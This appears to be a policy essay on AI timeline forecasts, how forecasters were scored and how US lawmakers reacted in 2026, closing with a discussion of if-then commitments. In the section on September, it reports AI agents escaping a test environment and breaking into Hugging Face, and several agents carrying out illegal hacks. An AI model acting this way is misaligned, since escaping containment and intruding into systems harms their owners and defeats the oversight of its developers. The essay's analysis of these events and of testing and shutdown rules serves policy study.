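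Shortly after the release, the White House adviser David Sacks said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The longer text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) shows that he meant the pessimists' prediction that the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, several companies' models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another.

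Sacks had a point, because *AI 2027* put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors later estimated the real lead at zero to two months. But the story's runaway self-improvement doesn't begin until 2027, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could refute it. Sacks also wrote that AI was improving strongly and that the situation could change, two qualifications that are hard to fit into a headline.

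Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would believe AI progress had slowed and see less need to prepare. It argued that progress was still rapid, citing METR's chart, and blamed OpenAI for not saving the name GPT-5 for a bigger advance. An adviser could thus lose credibility because of a product's name, even if he had never made a forecast about it.

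Leicht's argument therefore holds even when progress only seems to have stalled, a weaker condition than he set, because officials can relax then too. The second half of his argument also looked stronger in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration, which had revoked Biden's order on safety testing, came to see Anthropic's Mythos as a national security risk.

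### *AI 2027* marked by its authors

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have graded their own scenario, which few forecasters do. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction about 2025 a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, that would take about 32 months (21/0.65), which moves it to late 2027. Kokotajlo's team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the date further, to mid-2028.

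The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the story predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had shared, which contained an error.

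In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. Some of this improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. The update also reported new misses. Public concern about AI had not risen in the survey it used, and the Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story.

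The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the weights, so an independent grader might calculate a different pace. But they published enough detail for a critic to recalculate it, which vaguer forecasts don't allow. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. A forum review, *2025 in AI predictions*, marks his prediction "mostly false" but says it is hard to judge because AI is much better at some things than at others.

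### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute has found errors in the other direction. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that also produced the extinction estimates. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. One surprise proves little, but across all four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

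The participants expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines did, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

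That question has no final answer yet, because 33% is only a minimum for the 2026 result. The figure also depends on very few problems. A reader pointed out that the set had 15, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

A later survey produced a similar error. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, published before the survey closed, was already 3.1 hours.

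An adviser who quotes the panel's median date for AGI, 2050, should mention this record and explain the date's conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets these out. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if that happens. Half of that 80% gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The definition is also demanding, since the system must beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

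High benchmark scores may have smaller effects than people expect, so underestimating them does not prove that a forecast of 2050 is too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lets readers compare the two kinds of forecast. It scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited online, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

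| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
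| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately than real-world effects. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. An adviser who predicts a public outcry about AI may therefore lose credibility even if he is right about the technology.

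Good short-term forecasts don't show who is right about the long term. People in Epoch's survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on its short-term questions as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risk. If an adviser correctly predicts next year's AI test scores, a minister has reason to trust his forecast for the year after, but not much reason to trust his date for AGI.

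### Why did a moving date look like a failure?

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI that two of its authors gave over several years. They now define AGI as AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, but some of the older estimates used other definitions.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
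|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (Lifland in July, Kokotajlo in December) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian's headline about the latest changes was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus called the original scenario a fantasy and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled.

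The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had implied a confidence its authors never had. It added that some had compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median in the new one, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Scott Alexander, a co-author, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

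The authors admit that they did not make their old medians prominent. They also put a year in the title, so journalists are not solely to blame. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The title stayed the same even though that median had moved by publication.

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event has an even chance of happening, so he expects the date to pass without the event half the time. The median also moves later as time passes without the event. The range that Ord reports for Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of such AI by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033, with a median of 2030. If the AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the remaining probability is 72%. The new median is the date by which the original range reaches 28% plus half of that 72%, or 64%,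 which is just after January 2033. The median has moved by about three years, although the forecaster made no mistake and learned nothing except that the event hadn't happened yet.

A forecast that gave an event a 95% chance of happening by 2027 would be seriously undermined if 2027 passed without it. Repeated revisions in one direction would also be a bad sign if they were larger than the passing of time explains, because a forecaster who can predict his next revision should make it now. Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

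An official can still reasonably object to swings of this size. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and nobody could plan a budget around a date that moves about four decades in less than five years. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them harder to check, because if a government slows AI down and the date passes, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

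### Do false alarms reduce trust?

No published study seems to have tested whether a missed AI forecast makes officials trust an adviser less. The closest research is on weather warnings, and its results conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29%.

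*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people in areas with more false alarms thought tornado warnings were less accurate, trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond. Tornadoes that struck without a warning also reduced trust, so an adviser who never gives a date risks losing trust too.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false tornado alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, so they had missed or forgotten some of the false alarms, and those can't have reduced their trust.

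Officials are less likely to forget a missed AI forecast than the public is to forget a false tornado warning. A tornado warning expires within hours and few people have reason to bring it up again, whereas a politician's opponents can quote a failed AI forecast for years. Weather services also issue so many warnings that people can learn how often to believe them. A minister may hear only one or two AI forecasts with specific dates, too few to learn much about an adviser's accuracy. The tornado studies support the worry that false alarms can do damage, but because of these differences they can't show how much damage a false alarm would do in a ministry.

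*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that comes closer to an official's job. Participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salting a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's recommendation. Making the computer slightly less prone to false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed its advice. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

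### What can an adviser do about it?

This result supports giving a probability along with the date, and a simple calculation shows why this should help. Suppose a minister considers two advisers equally reliable. One gives a 20% chance that a particular AI system will exist by the end of 2027, and the other gives 2%. If the system doesn't appear by then, her confidence that the first adviser is the better guide should fall only from 50% to 45%, because he also thought this outcome likely. If he had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. If he said 20% and the system does appear, it should rise to 91%.

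Real audiences may not reason like this. Kokotajlo and his colleagues stressed their uncertainty, but the headlines left it out. Giving a probability protects the adviser only if people repeat it along with the predicted date.

Advisers can also state in advance what would prove them wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to clearly falsify Anthropic's forecast by the middle of 2027, but finds it unclear what probability the company gave it. Sceptics can risk being proved wrong too. The forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. People will probably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully", so a measurable condition would be better.

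Exact wording also matters when others report a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a rapid-progress scenario a 23% probability, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). This shows that precise conditions help critics find errors, but not that officials trust a forecaster more for stating them.

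Publishing scores has clearer benefits for accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But neither the individual forecasters nor the median did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. For a measurable quantity over a year or two, an adviser could therefore start from the trend and a panel's median, then explain any departure from them. Scoring may hurt his reputation somewhat at first, since journalists drew their headlines from the revisions that the AI Futures Project openly reported. It also gives him a record to cite when someone claims that all such forecasts have failed.

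Finally, an adviser can recommend measures that don't depend on the forecast date. Leicht proposed giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow AI themselves, so they could respond to either a plateau or a jump. O'Shaughnessy wanted officials to work on existing problems such as privacy and discrimination. Neither tested whether this approach preserves trust, but staff who can test AI systems would be useful even if AGI came late, as Sarma and colleagues argued.

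Advice without a forecast spares the adviser the risk of being publicly wrong, but it can fail to win funding. If a finance minister asks why she should pay for AI testers this year rather than in 2030, the answer depends on how soon a dangerous system is likely to appear, so the adviser will need a forecast.

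## Did trends or events move Washington in 2026?

Members of the US Congress had heard forecasts about AI for years before 2026. That year they also learned that AI systems had broken into real companies' computers, and a researcher resigned from a leading AI company to warn that the technology could kill everyone. The order of these events gives only a rough test of what gets a legislature's attention, because several possible causes overlapped and many lawmakers faced elections in November.

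### April: a roundtable on AI turns to destruction

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let only selected customers use its new model, Mythos, because the model was so good at getting past computer security. Soon afterwards, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. The Associated Press reports that each member came with a different worry, such as federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography of real people, or AI's energy use.

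Eric Burlison, who chaired the discussion, praised a company's automated factories and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. But many members were anxious about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room but wanted the government to pay for safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire" in ten years.

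Mythos gave these lawmakers a product to ask about and a company to question. AP reports no proposal that they agreed on.

### June: from a growth curve to five policy areas

On June 11, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a growth trend to argue for a legislative programme. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. If the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", he expects AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

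The scaling laws contain no dates, so to predict "a year or two" Amodei has to assume that companies will keep adding computing power at about the recent pace and that models which predict text better will keep doing better work. He calls the outcome likely but doesn't give a probability or say what measurement would show whether the "country of geniuses" had arrived.

His proposals rely on this forecast less than his title suggests. Amodei says that he and others "could see clearly where the exponential was going" but could not convince most policymakers, who saw AI as something like a new consumer app. He also concedes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported state laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.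 By his account, Mythos changed this because it proved that AI was strategically important to whole countries. He argues that Mythos now justifies binding rules and that the exponential trend makes them urgent.

| Policy area | Examples of Amodei's proposals | What the case for them depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Outside testing of the largest models, with government power to block their release | Cyber risks that Mythos had already shown, and others he expects soon |
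| Jobs and taxes | Better job statistics and wage insurance, then long-term income support if losses prove large and permanent | Measured job losses, for the most expensive step |
| Science | Standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some drug tests | AI methods that work well enough to replace those tests |
| Civil liberties | A ban on fully autonomous weapons at home and on bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance | Mostly existing gaps in the law, which AI makes more serious |
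| Geopolitics | A coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips and denies them to adversaries | AI becoming the main source of national power |

An official who rejects the forecast could still support the ban on buying personal data, since that loophole predates AI. She would find the chip coalition harder to support, because Amodei defends it by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. His testing rule falls between the two in how much it depends on the forecast. It resembles the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would apply to models above "a threshold of compute", but the essay gives no number.

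### Does the forecaster profit from his forecast?

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown in AI development just days after filing to sell shares to the public. It also reports that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic CEO says AI growth is exponential. Anthropic research says otherwise* (2026), which reprints a Mashable article, made the same objection to Amodei's essay, noting that he was about to gain from the share offering and that he used the word "exponential" six times.

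The article also quoted Anthropic's technical documents against him, though they don't contradict the essay. In one, the company credited the gains it could identify to human research, not AI. In another, it reported no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress. Exponential growth requires only a constant doubling time, whereas a twofold acceleration would halve that time. Anthropic had denied only that AI was causing such an acceleration.

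The financial motive remains, because investors who believe the forecast will pay more for the shares. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* notes that Amodei wrote in 2024 that too much "talking your book", or praising one's own investments, was bad for the soul. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the claim, and outsiders have begun to do so. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR published the result on November 5, and Chan and Huamani report it in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI.

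METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It warned that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Anthropic also blacked out parts of the report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR's estimate is therefore better evidence than Anthropic's word, but outsiders can't fully verify it.

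Amodei's defenders can add that his policies would cost Anthropic money, since a government that can block models could block Anthropic's. The day after he published the essay, the Commerce Department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its newest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). His later call for a slowdown came ahead of a potential Anthropic IPO. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, the banks handling the offering might lower their valuation or postpone the sale.

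But a rule that burdens Anthropic may burden its rivals more. In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) argues that suspicion of freely downloadable models helps a company that charges for access to closed ones. The warnings did not frighten investors away. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, the largest initial public offering in history, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. A lawmaker who worries about the company's motives could ask whether she would support its proposed testing rule if a university had written it.

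### September: a resignation and a burst of bills

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Anthropic disclosed a similar episode involving its models. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, but its terms were still unclear in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

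On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had quit Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

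Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, describes what members of Congress proposed on September 9. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new federal agency. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, each wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Bernie Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing the following week.

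Other lawmakers already had bills to promote. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill that would require a "kill switch" for shutting AI systems down. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill about AI that could help cause nuclear or biological disasters, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, hoped to make progress on it with her. Sanders and Greg Casar announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

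On September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Amodei gave two reasons for the new concern: AI's abilities were compounding faster than the industry's understanding of how to control them, and several AI agents had carried out illegal hacks. Two days later, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

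### What reasons did lawmakers give?

Lieu's reason was that people must be able to turn off AI systems that go rogue. Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff." Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called regulation "so straightforward" compared with fixing the budget deficit, because even the industry wanted it. Another Democrat, Joe Morelle, wanted AI to be a priority in the next Congress and said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing.

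Sanders called AI "rapidly evolving", but none of the lawmakers quoted in these reports mentioned a doubling time or a scaling law. In public they talked mainly about control, fear and who was to blame. They may have discussed trends in private, and reporters may have left out remarks about doubling times because they make dull quotations.

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time and that this was "obviously a wake-up call". His claim is doubtful if taken literally, because academics had attended the April roundtable and advocates had held hundreds of meetings on Capitol Hill. But only a few of the 535 members of Congress attended the roundtable, and many of the meetings were with staff. Coxon's warning also reached members directly, through a public post.

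Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic, so critics could not easily accuse him of promoting them and questioned his independence instead. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Wilcox cites later reporting that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Professional publicity might help explain how fast the warning spread, but it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

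A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A dramatic forecast can therefore lose some listeners long before its predicted date. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save the member's own staff from having to study the subject.

### The case against emergency legislation

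House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that if Congress "races in" with an emergency session to regulate AI, the United States will lose the race to China. He urged lawmakers not to panic and to handle AI as they had earlier technologies, and he wanted them to meet the heads of the AI companies. President Donald Trump had previously supported kill switches and other safety steps, while warning that burdensome rules could cause the country to lose its lead. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

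Johnson's warning against haste has merit. Nobody had published the text of the Senate's bipartisan bill on catastrophic risk by mid-September, and the House had only four working days left before the election. Lawmakers in an emergency session would have had little time to read any bill before voting on it. Amodei, who wants binding rules, had also argued that laws written too early can miss the most serious risks.

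The argument about China is stronger against some proposals than others. If the United States alone paused advanced AI, Chinese companies could catch up. A duty to report accidents or keep a working off switch would probably delay American companies much less than a pause. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, responded to the competition with China by calling for talks with Beijing on safety rules and testing. Moran, the Republican behind the kill-switch bill, shared some of Johnson's concern. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking.

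Some opponents doubted the motives behind the alarm. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for government regulation "naked political activism". Control of Congress was at stake in November, so both parties had an interest in how voters saw the issue.

### November: an election and a scandal

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which cites the poll.

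The poll combined AI with data centres, so it can't separate people who feared losing control of AI from people who feared higher electricity bills. Congress moved faster on electricity costs. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The bill still needed a final vote.

A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia also increased support for tighter chip exports. In late October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. Lawmakers from both parties then pressed for export restrictions in the annual defence bill, with support from Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Several of the chip bills were already before Congress when the scandal broke, and Amodei had endorsed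 two of them in June.

Democrats could not agree on who should write AI legislation. AI affects defence, energy, jobs and consumer protection, which different committees oversee. In September, Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* describes a similar plan from Senator John Hickenlooper in November and Van Hollen's support for a joint committee of both chambers. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also recommended a joint select committee, mainly to address AI systems that automate AI research.

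Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a select panel in order to protect their own powers. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not taken a position on a joint committee. Neither chamber had created a new panel by early December, and Republicans controlled the hearing schedule until January. On the day of Schumer's re-election, the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) was about how AI improves American lives.

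### Which explanation fits the timing?

Evidence about trends does not explain why Congress reacted in September. METR had published its chart of task lengths in 2025, and according to Amodei, the growth curve had failed for years to convince most policymakers. METR's report on Anthropic can't have influenced the September bills, because it came out two days after the midterm elections. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) describes that report as the main new evidence behind the AI Futures Project's decision to bring its forecast forward by five months.

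Trends may still have influenced the ideas behind the response. Amodei believed in the exponential trend and supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois before this year's break-ins. Lieu discussed a select committee with Jeffries the week before Coxon resigned. Some of September's ideas therefore predated the public alarm, although the reports don't show how much growth trends had influenced the people behind them. The incidents also depended on the trend in one sense, since weaker AI agents could not have broken into Hugging Face.

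Visible incidents influenced some lawmakers. Mythos worried many members at the April roundtable, and Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. But the break-in had been public for weeks before the burst of proposals. Congress was in recess for part of that time, which may explain the delay.

Coxon's resignation best matches the timing of the proposals, many of which appeared within a day or two of it. Insider testimony also seems persuasive elsewhere, since ControlAI's British briefings relied on expert statements and examples of AI behaviour and used few growth curves. But Coxon spoke after a summer of incidents, shortly before Congress returned and eight weeks before an election. The same post might have attracted far less attention in a quieter year. His warning was also a forecast for the end of the decade, so it is hard to tell whether policymakers responded to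 his testimony or to his prediction.

The election gave politicians a reason to respond to public worry. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But elections come every two years, so an election alone can't explain why AI became so prominent in this one. Some people blamed AI for a series of outages at banks and airlines, but the outages began on November 12, too late to affect the vote.

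I expect that trends persuaded some specialists to prepare proposals and that events gave politicians a reason to promote them. In Buchanan's account of the 2022 chip controls, the trend similarly convinced the advisers, but the public case didn't begin with it. One year in one country can't prove this explanation. Researchers could test it by collecting lawmakers' dated statements from before and after September 8 and recording whether each statement mentions forecasts, incidents, Coxon or voters. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, have started a related collection of lawmakers' plans for investigations. Its latest entries concern Google's treatment of schools, Nvidia's chips and government surveillance, not the speed of AI progress.

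### Dates, thresholds or duties?

By early December, Congress had passed no law overseeing the most advanced AI models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill. The table uses press accounts to compare the main measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Date, threshold or duty |
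|---|---|---|
| Security review before release | Voluntary, since August | Terms unclear in September |
| Accord between Trump and six technology chiefs | Signed in September, voluntary | Internal and outside auditors assess safety |
| Rule on renting restricted chips through foreign data centres | Issued by the Commerce Department in November as an interim rule | Applies to chips above a technical limit |
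| Export ban on the most advanced chips to China | Proposed for the defence bill | Permanent ban above a technical limit |
| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Proposed | Duty to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems |
| Klobuchar's bill on catastrophic risk | In preparation | Duty to test models with government experts |
| FRONTIER Act, in a new version by Representative Lori Trahan | Under revision | Duties to report incidents, and to disclose and audit AI that helps build new models |
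| Sanders's bill on superintelligence | Proposed | Permanent ban above a level of intelligence |

None of these accounts includes a growth rate or a date by which AI is expected to reach some capability. Most of the proposals for AI models create duties to test, report or keep control. Only the ban on superintelligence depends mainly on how capable a system becomes. The chip measures use clearer limits, because engineers can measure a chip's performance more easily than a model's intelligence. Terms such as "most powerful" or "frontier" still need definitions so that companies know whether a rule applies to them, and Sanders's ban needs a test for superintelligence.

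Lawmakers who disagree about timing can support the same measure if it leaves out dates, as ControlAI's statement does. They may also support it for different reasons. Owen Daniels of CSET suggests this when he advises Democrats to align their bills with the White House's March framework, which covers subjects including children, electricity costs and copyright. He doubts that such bills would easily satisfy voters who want all their concerns addressed.

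Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of advanced AI developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because of greater public interest and new state laws. But if Congress passes a reporting law in 2027 that does not specify how to respond when an AI system escapes its developer's control, officials would have to rely on existing powers or ask Congress for new ones. Almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had not agreed on a response.

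## Can a rule act on a trend without a settled forecast?

A legislature can decide how to respond to an event without knowing when it will happen. For example, it can pass a rule that takes effect once an AI system manages a week-long network intrusion, even if members disagree about whether that will happen by 2028. A member who expects it next year and one who expects it in 2045 can both vote for the rule, since the second thinks the rule will impose little burden for a long time. They still have to agree on what counts as the event, how to detect it and what should happen then.

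### The parts of an if-then commitment

Under an if-then commitment, a stated measure takes effect when someone observes a stated capability or event. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In December of that year, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest in the idea from governments and industry leaders.

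His main example is an AI model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only if it reliably withholds this advice, even from a determined user. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A developer that can't do both must not release the model, and probably has to pause further development once there are warning signs.

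Karnofsky defines the capability fairly precisely. The user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and with the model's help has a chance of success above, say, 10%. He leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

The test is harder to design. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which nobody could allow. Researchers can replace the dangerous pathogen with a harmless one, but such experiments are slow and expensive, so most tests consist of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly would make a poor adviser, so these tests can show that a model isn't dangerous. They can't show that a model is dangerous, because even one that answers well might fail to guide a novice through laboratory work.

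By 2025 such quizzes no longer offered much reassurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It acted before anyone had shown that the model had the capability, as Karnofsky recommends.

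The safeguards also need a test. A "red team" of specialists can try to get dangerous help from the protected model, and approve the safeguards only if they can't get it. Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In the policies Karnofsky describes, the company decides both, though some companies promise to involve their boards or outside auditors. He did not expect companies to keep voluntary promises when large commercial opportunities were at stake, and thought that regulation might be possible from about 2026.

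A clause in a British law might read as follows, with invented figures:

> If an AI model succeeds in at least half its attempts at network intrusions that take a skilled human 14 hours, its developer must notify the AI Security Institute within seven days and start building safeguards. If the model succeeds as often at intrusions that take 40 hours, its developer may not release it or publish its weights until the Institute has tried for 30 days, and failed, to make the model carry out such an intrusion with its safeguards on. The Institute designs the tests and measures both thresholds with the safeguards off. A developer may appeal to a court, but the restriction applies until the court rules.

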